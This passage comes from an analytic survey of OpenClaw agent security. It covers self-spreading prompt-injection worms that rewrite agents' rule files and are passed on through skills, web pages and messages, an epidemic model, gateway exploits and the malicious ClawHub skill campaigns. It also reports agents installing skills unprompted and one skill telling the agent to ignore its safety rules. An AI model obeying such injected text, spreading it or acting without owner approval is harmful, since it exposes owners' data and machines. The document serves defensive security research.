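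The researchers planted the worm in the first agent and then left the agents alone. The infected agent had up to three attempts to persuade its target, each lasting up to eight conversation turns. A trial counted as a success only if the target's rule file had changed, the harmful action had left a trace on the disk after a restart, and the target then sent out the worm's text in response to a harmless prompt in a new chat.

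| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skills were the most reliable route overall. GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted most instructions in web pages and direct messages, but followed those in a skill about nine times out of ten. But the 82% figure is probably too high for a real marketplace. Zhang and colleagues list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of the experiment, so the trials don't seem to account for the chance that an agent declines to install the skill. The trials also don't account for the chance that ClawHub's automatic malware scan rejects it.

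The attack's success seems to depend on the harmful action, although the researchers conclude that it doesn't. Collecting information succeeded in 69% of trials, wasting resources in 62% and fetching orders in 57%. With 750 trials for each action, the 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. For GLM-5 and direct messages, the rate fell from 62% for collecting information to 16% for fetching orders. Lasting control of many machines may therefore be harder to gain than the average success rate implies.

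Repeated attempts also raised the worm's average success rate, from 46% on the first attempt to 63% after up to three. The researchers think that repeated conversation wears down a model's caution. That may be true, but models respond somewhat randomly, so several attempts would succeed more often than one even if the models' caution never changed.

Some agents spread the worm without harming their own machines, so their owners would have no damage to notice. Kimi-K2.5 stored the text in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but ran the harmful action in only 48%, because it often refused the suspicious command after the restart.

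In a separate test, none of 90 infected agents removed the text from its rule file over five restarts each. An owner could find the change by comparing the file with a saved copy, but would need a reason to check.

### How far a chain gets

To test whether the worm could keep spreading, Zhang and colleagues also ran 90 chains of up to five hops, where a hop is one infection of a new agent. On average, the chains reached 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Judging by these averages, about 24 of the 30 skill chains and 10 of the 30 web chains reached the fifth hop, but almost none of the direct-message chains did. The researchers apparently ran this test with MiniMax-M2.5, their default and the easiest model to infect, so chains of agents using other models would probably be shorter.

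Direct messages did worse because each agent had to write the instructions out again. Small changes accumulated until an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague. Skills and web pages avoid this problem because the agent only passes on a name or a link, and the next agent reads the original.

An attacker can partly overcome the loss. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used language models to search for text that keeps its effect after an agent summarizes or rewords it. Their worm made three hops across different agent programs without being adapted to each one. They withheld the programs' names while the developers worked on fixes. They also gave few figures, so it's hard to say how reliably the worm spread.

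The basic method also works outside OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues adapted their worm for Hermes Agent, an independent program from Nous Research. Hermes has a scanner that checks new skills against more than 65 rules. It blocked the worm's original skills every time but flagged nothing in the rewritten ones. The adapted worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the skill route in OpenClaw. Part of the difference arises because Hermes loads a skill's full text only when the agent needs it.

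### The epidemic model

Zhang and colleagues estimate how the worm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, the number of active installations in the project's own statistics for April 2026. They use a standard model for diseases that leave no immunity, so a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. In each cycle, an infected agent contacts *k* others and infects each with probability *s*, and owners clean a share γ of the infected agents.

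At first, almost every agent is uninfected, so each infected agent causes *k* × *s* new infections per cycle. The researchers assume *k* = 5. With MiniMax-M2.5's success rate, this gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections, and with Kimi-K2.5's it gives 5 × 0.40 = 2. Growth slows later because more and more of an agent's contacts already have the worm. If *i* is the infected share, it changes at the rate

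d*i*/d*t* = βc × *i* × (1 − *i*) − γc × *i*

where βc = ln(1 + *k* × *s*) and γc = −ln(1 − γ). The logarithms convert growth and cleaning per cycle into continuous rates. The infected share stops changing when new infections balance cleaning, which happens at

*i* = 1 − γc/βc.

For Kimi-K2.5, βc = ln(1 + 2) = 1.099. If owners clean 5% of infections per cycle, γc = −ln(0.95) = 0.051, and the infected share settles at 1 − 0.051/1.099, or about 95%. If they clean half per cycle, γc = −ln(0.5) = 0.693, and the share settles at about 37%.

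The table adds MiniMax-M2.5 and two much lower success rates that the researchers didn't consider, using the same formula and five contacts.

| Success rate | Infected share if owners clean 5% per cycle | Infected share if owners clean 50% per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (MiniMax-M2.5) | 97% | 58% |
| 40% (Kimi-K2.5) | 95% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | The worm dies out |
| 1% | The worm dies out | The worm dies out |

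When owners clean few infections, the worm's success rate makes little difference. The worm dies out only if *k* × *s* is below γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.053 when owners clean 5% of infections per cycle. Even a worm that fails 95% of the time would infect most agents, because each infected agent would meet five others per cycle for about 20 cycles on average. The result therefore depends mostly on the number of contacts and how quickly owners respond, and Zhang and colleagues measured neither.

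### How realistic the assumptions are

Zhang and colleagues estimate that infection in a population of agents running MiniMax-M2.5 would approach its final level within seven or eight cycles, but they don't say how long a cycle lasts. Owners would have almost no time to react if a cycle lasts a few minutes, while a cycle of a week might allow OpenClaw's developers to release a fix before infection reaches that level.

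The model also assumes uniform mixing, so any agent can meet any other, but many personal agents probably talk mainly to their owners. An agent that shares no chat or forum with other agents has no contacts to pass the worm to, and an isolated group of agents can't infect those outside it. In the model, the worm dies out if there is only one contact per cycle, the success rate is the average 63%, and half of infections are cleaned.

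A forum such as Moltbook comes closer to uniform mixing because any agent can read any post, but a text worm seems to have more trouble spreading there than in private conversations. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built agents modeled on OpenClaw and had another language model repeatedly rewrite self-spreading texts, keeping the versions that spread best. Some of these texts got agents to delete files or install unknown software, and they spread through long chains of paired agents. On a local copy of Moltbook, the same method produced no successful text. Agents were more suspicious of posts, other posts competed for their attention, and their own reposts weakened the message. Only a version that combined text with an installation program spread moderately well, and it relied on the program to overwrite the agent's character file directly.

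The success rate is also uncertain, because it comes from a quiet relay in which an infected agent could spend up to 24 turns on one target. If Kimi-K2.5's first-attempt rate of 22% is closer to a real encounter, the infected share with 50% cleaning falls from 37% to 7%. But the success rate leaves out agents that pass on the worm without running the harmful action. If the estimate instead uses the 55% of trials in which Kimi-K2.5 passed on the worm, the share rises from 37% to 48%. Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly than in their tests in real chats, which have other messages, people who might notice, and agents with different settings.

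Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested a worm in a more realistic setting, an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been active for weeks. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and woke every few minutes. The researchers sent one agent a message, presented as a relay game, that asked it to send back its owner's private wallet data and forward the instructions to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed data. It then returned to the first agent and circulated for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then, it had caused more than 100 language model calls, which the owners paid for.

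This worm didn't need to change any files because the agents were running and would forward messages. The experiment also shows how short a cycle can be. But six agents are too few to estimate how far the worm would have spread among the other hundred or so, and the experiment doesn't give a success rate for the epidemic model.

### Differences between models

The five models in the AgentWorm trials date from early 2026 or before, and none came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested models from all three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the worm's text even when the researchers had put it in the agent's character file. It deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't always safer. The researchers had developed the texts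 against Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which may make the other models look more resistant than they would be against a worm designed for them. They also tried to develop texts specifically against Sonnet 4.6, but failed.

If some language models almost always refuse the worm's instructions, the epidemic model overestimates the final share of infected agents. It gives every agent the same chance of infection at every contact, so an agent that refuses once can still be infected later. If half of all agents ran a language model that always refused, at most half could catch the worm, and half of each infected agent's contacts would be with agents it could not infect.

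In the model, a cleaned agent is also assumed to be as vulnerable as before, but an owner who has just removed a worm would probably change the agent's settings or language model. Agents may also protect each other. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had been warned about texts that spread this way sometimes persuaded infected agents to clean their own files. Microsoft Research reports that after one agent wrote a popular manifesto about privacy, other agents echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked earlier.

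The epidemic model relies on too many guesses to forecast how a worm would spread through OpenClaw's 40,000 installations. It is still useful for showing why preventing infection is better than occasional cleaning, which can't keep up with a worm that has many contacts.

### No known outbreak among personal agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched for worms on the real Moltbook, using about 1.4 million posts up to March 18, 2026. They removed posts about a heavily advertised cryptocurrency token, which left about 700,000. They then searched for phrases about reposting or changing an agent's files, which narrowed the set to about 35,000. Using a language model, they classified about 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, as attempts to start something that spreads. Finally, they looked for later posts with the same links, wording or meaning.

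The researchers found several attempts to spread instructions from agent to agent, but no sustained spread. One post asked agents to write in a particular community, save this request in their memory and add the full invitation to all their future posts. Seven accounts with closely synchronized timing wrote most of the posts that followed. Some other agents did as the invitation asked, but the activity ended soon after the seven accounts stopped, so the invitation had spread at most one step, from those accounts to other agents.

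Crustafarianism, the agents' religion, was the closest case to a real worm. Its installation command replaced an agent's character and memory files with the religion's own versions. Posting continued for a while after the most active account slowed down, but other agents made fewer than ten posts with the installation command. People may also have caused some of the spread, since the religion attracted a lot of attention online.

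This search covered only Moltbook's first seven weeks and would have missed a worm that spread through private chats or used subtle language. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reported that there was still no evidence of successful spread outside experiments. In October, Anthropic warned that agents might be months away from copying themselves across household devices, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026).

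A different kind of worm wouldn't need its victims to have an agent. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses a language model to plan a separate break-in for each computer. The program copied itself to an average of 61.8% of the machines on an isolated test network.

### Warnings, command limits and the sandbox

Zhang and colleagues tested several defenses with four of their five models, leaving out Nemotron-3-Super. Without any defense, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials. General advice in the workspace files to be careful lowered this to 55%. Adding a rule that outside content is data and not instructions lowered it only to 53%. When the files also told the agent never to change its own rules because of a message, web page or skill, the worm still succeeded in 37% of trials. In many of the failures, the agent read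 both the warning and the worm's text in its rule file but followed the worm's step-by-step instructions, which were more specific.

In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a one-paragraph warning worked much better and almost completely stopped the spread. It told agents about texts that try to spread themselves and asked them to refuse any task that they were also supposed to pass on. The researchers then tried more than 150 new texts against Claude Haiku 4.5 with this warning, and none got further than one hop.

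Each warning requires the agent to recognize a different kind of request. A request to change a rule file can look like ordinary setup, especially in a skill, whereas a request to copy a message to every new contact is unusual. The warning about copying may therefore be easier to apply, but the two teams also used different models and worms, and nobody seems to have tested it against AgentWorm. Owners can add such a paragraph with little effort, though they shouldn't rely on it alone.

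The software's own controls don't depend on the model recognizing anything. Zhang and colleagues compared two of them:

| Setting | Rule file changed | Harmful action ran | Text passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Command line off, or only a few reading commands allowed | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting the command line stopped all three harmful actions but hardly slowed the worm's spread. OpenClaw has a separate tool for editing files, which the restriction doesn't cover, so the agent could still change its rules and infect others. A harmful action that doesn't need the command line could also get around the restriction.

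The sandbox stopped the worm in every trial. Any edits the agent made to its rule file affected only a temporary copy. OpenClaw deleted that copy at the end of the session, so the next session started with the owner's original file. This works with any model, but only if the sandbox can't write to the real workspace. If an owner gives the sandbox write access so that the agent can update its own notes, the worm can use that access too. The sandbox also might not stop a worm like Microsoft's, which spread through messages without storing anything. To contain that kind of worm, Microsoft Research recommends limiting how often agents can send messages and how many times a message can be passed on, and isolating agents that seem to be spreading something.

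Zha and Wang propose a defense that would let agents keep writing files. They describe a stored worm as a sequence in time,

W ≺ R ≺ A

where the agent writes text from outside to a file (W), the software later puts that file in front of the model (R), and the model then takes a risky action (A). The symbol ≺ means "comes before". None of the steps has to be dangerous by itself, so the software should interrupt the sequence. Their system keeps files with outside text from returning to the model unchecked, locks the fixed rule files, and withholds risky actions after the agent has had to read something from outside. They prove that no worm can complete the sequence through files under these rules. The proof assumes that the software keeps track of which text came from outside, even after the model has rewritten it, and this is the same difficulty that systems for labeling memories face.

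### How many owners use the sandbox

To learn which settings people use, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find through GitHub's public search on April 27, 2026. They found 104 files in 88 projects: 49 templates, 36 backups of users' settings, 14 files from active installations and five that weren't in the expected format. After removing duplicates and unreadable files, they had 82.

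None of the 82 files turned on the sandbox, and only three restricted commands, but 51 (62%) required a login for the gateway, including 29 of the 36 backups. Many of the owners had evidently thought about security, but a login doesn't stop a worm that arrives through a chat.

These files are a small and unusual sample from 40,000 installations. People who publish their settings may be less careful or more experienced than others. Finding no sandbox use in 14 active installations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 23%. But the sandbox is off by default and most people keep default settings, so probably few owners use it.

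Templates are unlikely to change this. The researchers also examined 393 ready-made character files from two popular collections, and 55% had no security rules. They report in one place that fewer than five of the files had a rule protecting the agent's own configuration, and in another that none did.

Some owners tried stricter settings but gave up on them. Zhang and colleagues found 14 public reports of problems with OpenClaw's system for approving commands. In one, approving one harmless command permanently allowed the entire command line. One owner spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and went back to a weaker setting. The researchers recommend that OpenClaw turn on the sandbox by default.

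## Web pages and internet scanners that reach the agent's gateway

An attacker who can log in to the gateway doesn't need to mislead a model, as AgentWorm did. The gateway holds the agent's settings, including those for the sandbox that stopped the worm, and carries out the requests of anyone who logs in as the owner. In early 2026, researchers found two ways for an ordinary web page to log in. Scanning companies also found tens of thousands of gateways that anyone on the internet could contact directly.

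### How a web page reaches a program on the same machine

By default, the gateway accepts connections only at the loopback address, which only programs on the same computer can reach. The owner's browser is one of those programs, and it runs code from every site the owner visits, so that code can also connect to the loopback address.

Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data from another server unless that server allows it. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026), a technical report from Oasis Security, explains that this rule doesn't cover WebSockets, the lasting two-way connections that the gateway uses. For a WebSocket, the browser only sends the server an Origin header naming the site the page came from. The server has to use that header to decide whether to accept the connection.

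In February 2026, protection depended on the browser. Safari blocked such connections from secure web pages. Chrome and Edge had begun to ask for permission before a page contacted the local machine, but not when the page used a WebSocket. Firefox's prompt covered WebSockets, but it was on by default only for people who had chosen strict tracking protection.

### A link that gave away the token

Owners manage OpenClaw through a control page in the browser. The page needs the gateway's address, and until late January 2026 it accepted an address included in a link. The public catalogue of software flaws lists this as CVE-2026-25253.

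depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), from a company that sells code-scanning software, traces the flaw through three steps. The control page saved the address in the link, connected to it at once, and sent the owner's gateway token. Each step is reasonable if the address belongs to the owner's gateway. If an attacker had written the link, the token went to the attacker's server.

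The attacker couldn't use the token to connect directly to a gateway that listens only on the owner's machine, but the attacker's page was still open in the owner's browser and could connect from there. At the time, the gateway didn't check the Origin header, so it accepted the connection, and the stolen token completed the login. The page could then turn off approval for commands, move them out of the sandbox and run any command. The owner only had to visit one page for the attack to work. The sandbox didn't prevent it because the token included the right to change the sandbox's settings.

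The control page should have asked before connecting to a new address, and the gateway should have refused connections from unrelated sites. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the fix made the control page ask first. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and says it affected anyone who had logged in to the control page.

*CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists all versions before 2026.1.29 as affected. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports that the project released 2026.1.29 on January 30. depthfirst published the details two days later, so owners had little time to update before attackers could read how the flaw worked. depthfirst also advised owners to replace any token that might have leaked.

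The agent's own tools had a similar flaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) found that a tool call could also name a gateway address, and the software would connect to it and send the token. This attack needed only a message that misled the model into making such a call, without the owner clicking anything. The paper also describes how three flaws in the gateway and the program that runs its commands, each rated moderate or high, could be combined to turn one tool call into control of the host.

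### A password guessed by a web page

Less than four weeks after the January fix, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) described another way for a malicious web page to connect to the gateway. By then, the gateway checked the Origin header, but only for connections that identified themselves as the control page or the chat page. Programs such as the command-line tool don't run in a browser, so the developers had exempted them. Code on a malicious page could identify itself as the command-line tool and skip the check.

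The page still needed the gateway's password, but a second exemption let it guess rapidly. The gateway normally allowed ten login attempts a minute and then locked the sender out for five minutes, but it didn't count failed attempts from the same machine. In Oasis Security's tests, a page tried more than 300 passwords a second, which is fast enough to try a list of 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute. Under the normal limit, that would have taken more than 16 hours, and the owner would have had to keep the page open throughout.

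The gateway normally asked the owner to approve each new device, but under a third exemption it silently approved devices on the same machine, so the page could register as a trusted device.

Guessing works only against passwords that people choose. A gateway token is a long random string, so owners who used one instead of a password should have been safe from this attack unless their token had been stolen.

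Once logged in, the page could send the agent messages and read its past conversations. It could also edit workspace files, add scheduled jobs and install skills, and these changes would remain after the owner closed the page. The owner was unlikely to notice the break-in, because no prompt appeared and the gateway didn't log the failed guesses. The list of paired devices would have shown an unfamiliar entry unless the attacker deleted it. Neither depthfirst nor Oasis Security reports that anyone used these flaws in a real attack.

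OpenClaw's developers rated the flaw high severity and released a fix within 24 hours of the report. Oasis Security gives the fixed version as 2026.2.25, while Techzine gives 2026.2.26. Techzine reports that the update tightened WebSocket checks and reduced trust in connections from the same machine.

Some papers confuse these flaws with each other or with flaws in other software. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes the password guessing as part of CVE-2026-25253. The two flaws have different causes and fixes, and an owner who thought they were the same might believe the January update fixed both.

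*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns two other CVE numbers to OpenClaw, CVE-2025-49596 and CVE-2025-6514. These appear to belong to MCP Inspector and mcp-remote, two separate tools for connecting language models to outside services. Both numbers are from 2025, and OpenClaw existed only for the last five weeks of that year.

### Gateways open to the whole internet

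An owner can also open the gateway to everyone by having it listen on all of the computer's network addresses instead of only the loopback address. Li and colleagues name three common reasons: a misconfigured container (a package that runs a program separately from the rest of the system), installation on a rented cloud server, and a deliberate choice. Owners may choose this so they can reach their agent while they are out, but an encrypted tunnel would let them do so without exposing the gateway.

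Programs that scan the internet find an exposed gateway quickly. If the gateway requires a login, the scanner's operator still needs a password, a token or a flaw that lets them bypass it. If it doesn't, anyone who finds the gateway can control the agent without tricking the owner or the model.

Published counts of exposed gateways range from about 900 to about 500,000 within three months, but they measure different things, so the range doesn't necessarily reflect rapid growth. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) and Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security ratings company Bitsight, all use internet scans.

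Another ratings company, SecurityScorecard, produced two figures, which appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. The two latest figures come from searches of Censys's data. CyberDesserts ran one search for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran the other during an interview with VentureBeat, as Claw Times reports.

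| Date (2026) | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Over 900 | Exposed gateways without a login | Qi and colleagues |
| January 31 | Over 21,000 | Exposed instances identified by that day | Censys |
| January 27 to February 8 | Over 30,000 | All instances seen at any time in 13 days | Cruz |
| February 3 | Over 17,500 | Exposed instances judged vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* |
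| February | 40,214 | Exposed instances, at 28,663 internet addresses | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February | Over 135,000 | A later count by the same company | *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* |
| Late March | About 500,000 | Result of a live search, terms not given | Claw Times |
| March 31 | 63,070 | Instances that had answered a scan within about a day | CyberDesserts |

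The 900 gateways are the most dangerous kind, but they are only a subset, so growth can't be measured from that number. Bitsight's figure is a total over 13 days and should be higher than a single-day count. Li and colleagues report more than 30,000 exposed instances in late March, but this may be Bitsight's older figure with the wrong date.

CVE-2026-25253 works only if the owner opens a malicious page or link, so a scanner could not use it alone to break into the 17,500 gateways Hunt.io counted. Gateways that were not reachable from the internet had the same flaw.

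Censys's data from January 31 and March 31 provide the most comparable figures, and suggest that exposure roughly tripled in two months if the two searches used similar criteria. CyberDesserts compares its March figure with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by 53%. That comparison doesn't establish the size of any fall, because it mixes scans from two companies that may not recognize or count instances in the same way. Exposure may well have peaked in February and then fallen as owners reacted to the warnings.

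Maor's figure of 500,000 is hard to reconcile with the 63,070 instances that CyberDesserts found at about the same time, also in Censys data. CyberDesserts published its search, which counted only instances that Censys had identified as OpenClaw on one of four ports (numbered connection points) and had scanned since the previous day. Maor's search may have been broader and included old records or pages that only mention OpenClaw. Because Maor's search terms are not available, the lower figure is the better estimate.

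Even 63,070 is more than the 40,000 active installations in OpenClaw's own statistics for April. Some owners may have turned off reporting, and scanners may count related programs, decoys set up by researchers, and running servers that nobody uses. Li and colleagues, however, cite more than 3 million monthly users for late April. These totals differ too much to determine what share of all gateways was exposed.

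About half of the exposed gateways in the March 31 search ran on servers from three Chinese cloud companies: Tencent (14,000), Alibaba (about 12,000) and Baidu (5,400). Gateways on home computers are harder to reach because home routers usually block incoming connections, which protects many owners who choose an unsafe setting. Some devices were reachable anyway, including a network storage device in Malaysia that also accepted remote desktop connections.

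Attackers look for such gateways. According to CyberDesserts, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port on March 31 and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs use the same port, so not all of these probes were aimed at OpenClaw. Between March 10 and April 13, the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 requests mentioning AI tools, including OpenClaw under its earlier name, on a decoy server. Neither source's figures measure successful break-ins. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches, but this doesn't show that anyone got in through OpenClaw.

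An owner can check for exposure by trying to open the gateway from outside the home network. Closing the gateway to the internet keeps scanners out, but a web page in the owner's browser can still try to reach it, so owners also need the updates, which each has to install separately.

### Where 470 reported flaws were

The two browser attacks are part of a much larger record. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted all 470 security advisories (notices that describe a flaw) filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Earlier counts of about 100 flaws probably left out advisories that had no number in the public catalogue.

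The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by February 16, or about four a day. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, more than 12 a day, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first wave. The remaining 247 arrived at about five a day.

| Component | February snapshot | By April 15 | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
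| Chat and messaging channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for which commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Passing tool calls to the tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox container | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model receives | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Operating system, model provider and links between agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway had the most advisories and the most serious ones. Seven were critical and 47 were high severity, together 45% of the gateway's total. Li and colleagues describe two of the worst gateway flaws. In one, a connecting program could declare itself an administrator, and the gateway didn't verify the claim. In the other, a token meant only for pairing a device could be exchanged for full control with a single request. In both cases, as in the Oasis Security attack, the gateway gave access based on something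 it should have checked.

The sandbox container had 39 advisories, two of them critical and 14 high. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that OpenClaw didn't enforce the isolation itself, so the strength of the isolation depended on how the container software was configured. A sandbox that stopped a text worm in every trial may therefore fail against a direct attack.

Only 11 advisories concern the text that the model receives, a category that includes prompt injection. OpenClaw's developers don't usually count prompt injection as a flaw by itself, so the low number doesn't mean that it is rare.

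In 13 of the early advisories, a channel recognized approved senders by a name that the sender could change, the same weakness that let a researcher impersonate Ash's owner on Discord. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, a stranger could pass as an approved person by copying their display name. On Telegram, a stranger could do so by claiming a username that the approved person had given up. Both services also assign permanent IDs, and the fixes made OpenClaw rely on those alone. Before the Telegram fix, one of the project's automatic tests checked that approval by username worked. The developers reversed the test, so it now checks that messages from senders approved only by username are blocked.

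The rules for commands had a different recurring problem. OpenClaw compared the text of each command with a list of permitted commands, but the same action can be written in many ways. Researchers kept finding variants that the comparison missed, and each could become its own advisory.

### Weak software or close inspection

A large number of advisories can mean that a program has many flaws, that many people have looked for them, or both. OpenClaw attracted exceptional attention, and a researcher who found a flaw in it could expect publicity. Li and colleagues write that a burst of nine entries on a security tracker in four days in March may reflect scrutiny of a prominent project as much as weak governance.

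Evidence from less public software supports this. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two commercial agent products that their IBM Research team tried to break into in 2025. Both had been developed and reviewed more strictly than a typical open-source project.

The first product repaired bugs in programmers' code. It ran only commands from an approved list, but some approved commands could start others, so the team could run any command. The team also reached internal storage that held copies of other customers' code. The second product, a platform for building agents, let users run code in a container that had too little isolation and kept data from earlier sessions. OpenClaw's command rules and sandbox have much the same weaknesses. Two products are too few to estimate how common such flaws are, but they show that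 a product can have few publicly listed flaws because few outsiders have looked for them.

Some of OpenClaw's flaws were avoidable. The messaging services document which IDs are permanent, but developers of separate channels made the same mistake because each wrote their own check. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared check would have prevented all 13 cases. The gateway's exemptions for local connections were harder to excuse by late February, because depthfirst had shown weeks earlier that a web page could connect to it from the owner's machine.

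The advisories are therefore good evidence that OpenClaw's security was weak in early 2026, but a poor basis for judging whether it was weaker than its competitors'. A fair comparison would need similar teams to spend similar amounts of time testing several agents.

If the number mainly reflected a rush of attention, new advisories should become rarer and less severe once researchers have found the easy flaws. The daily rate fell by more than half after February but was still above the rate during the first audit. Nobody seems to have published a comparable analysis of the advisories since April 15. OpenClaw has also released version 2.0 since then, so the April figures describe an older program, and an owner can't use them to judge how secure the current one is.

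## ClawHub: add-ons that run with the agent's access

Any skill the owner installs gets the gateway's access, even if the gateway has no flaws. OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills, ClawHub, grew from 2,857 skills at the start of February 2026 to more than 67,000 by June. In its first weeks, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

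### What installing a skill grants

A skill's instructions enter the model's context, and any code in the package runs with the agent's access. In February, OpenClaw warned that a malicious skill could therefore send out private data, run commands, write messages in the owner's name and download other programs.

A phone app has much less freedom than an OpenClaw skill. The phone's operating system runs each app in its own sandbox, and the app must request permission to use the camera, contacts or location. This works because the system can identify which app is making the request, whereas OpenClaw can't easily trace a tool call to the skill that led to it.

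Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, call the difference between what users approve and what a skill does the "consent gap". They describe a December 2025 demonstration in which Cato Networks researchers built a GIF-making skill that silently downloaded ransomware. After the user approved the skill once, it could read and write files and open network connections without asking again.

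An agent may also try to install skills by itself. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) ran skills in an isolated copy of OpenClaw and sent the agent hostile prompts. In one session, the agent tried more than eight times to install further skills after the user had disconnected. The attempts failed only because it wrote the skills' names in the wrong format. The software would otherwise have allowed the installations. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, so a current one might not behave this way.

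### The February campaign

At the start of February, the security company Koi (2026) checked every skill on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, so their share had fallen from about 12% to 8%.

A typical ClawHavoc skill was advertised as a way to summarize YouTube videos or track a cryptocurrency wallet. Its page looked professional but listed another program as a requirement. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners can't open. Mac users got a link to a web page with a script to paste into the command line. The script installed Atomic macOS Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, documents, chat logs and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency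 wallet.

The attack worked if either the owner or an agent with command-line access followed the instructions. Once started, the stealer ran independently of the agent, so deleting the skill would not have removed it.

Six of the malicious skills used other methods. Two searched a betting site as promised, but one line among hundreds of lines of working code gave the attacker remote control of the computer during an ordinary search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent out a file where OpenClaw stores secrets.

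VPN Central reports a higher count of 1,184 malicious packages by February 5. That count may include several versions of the same skill or packages that ClawHub had already removed. All 1,184 packages came from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. A limit on how many skills a new account could publish would have slowed the campaign.

Cisco researchers Chang, Narajala and Habler tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" and report that its instructions made the agent send data to a server controlled by the skill's author. The instructions also told the agent to ignore its safety rules and not to ask its owner first. Cisco's scanner found nine problems in the skill, two of them critical. The researchers concluded that OpenClaw "fails decisively", but they describe only one skill and give no success rate, so the test shows only that such an attack can work.

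They also found that someone had artificially pushed the skill to first place in the marketplace's ranking. Owners therefore can't rely on popularity to choose a safe skill, and download counts are a poor measure of how many people an attack reached.

### Malicious and vulnerable skills

Liu and colleagues found that 26% of about 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability. They collected the skills in December 2025 from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, so the figure doesn't describe ClawHub. Wang, Ba and colleagues credited the finding to Cisco, which was quoting Liu and colleagues.

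Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended it. For example, a skill counts as vulnerable if it installs another program without specifying the version, because an attacker could publish a harmful update of that program. This was the most common problem in a sample the researchers sorted by type. Only 5.2% of all skills had a pattern they rated high severity, meaning it strongly suggested malice or created an immediate risk.

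They classified the skills with software, which they checked against 200 skills that two experts had labeled by hand. The software found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills, and 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable. Several of the false alarms were legitimate security tools, which need access to sensitive files to work.

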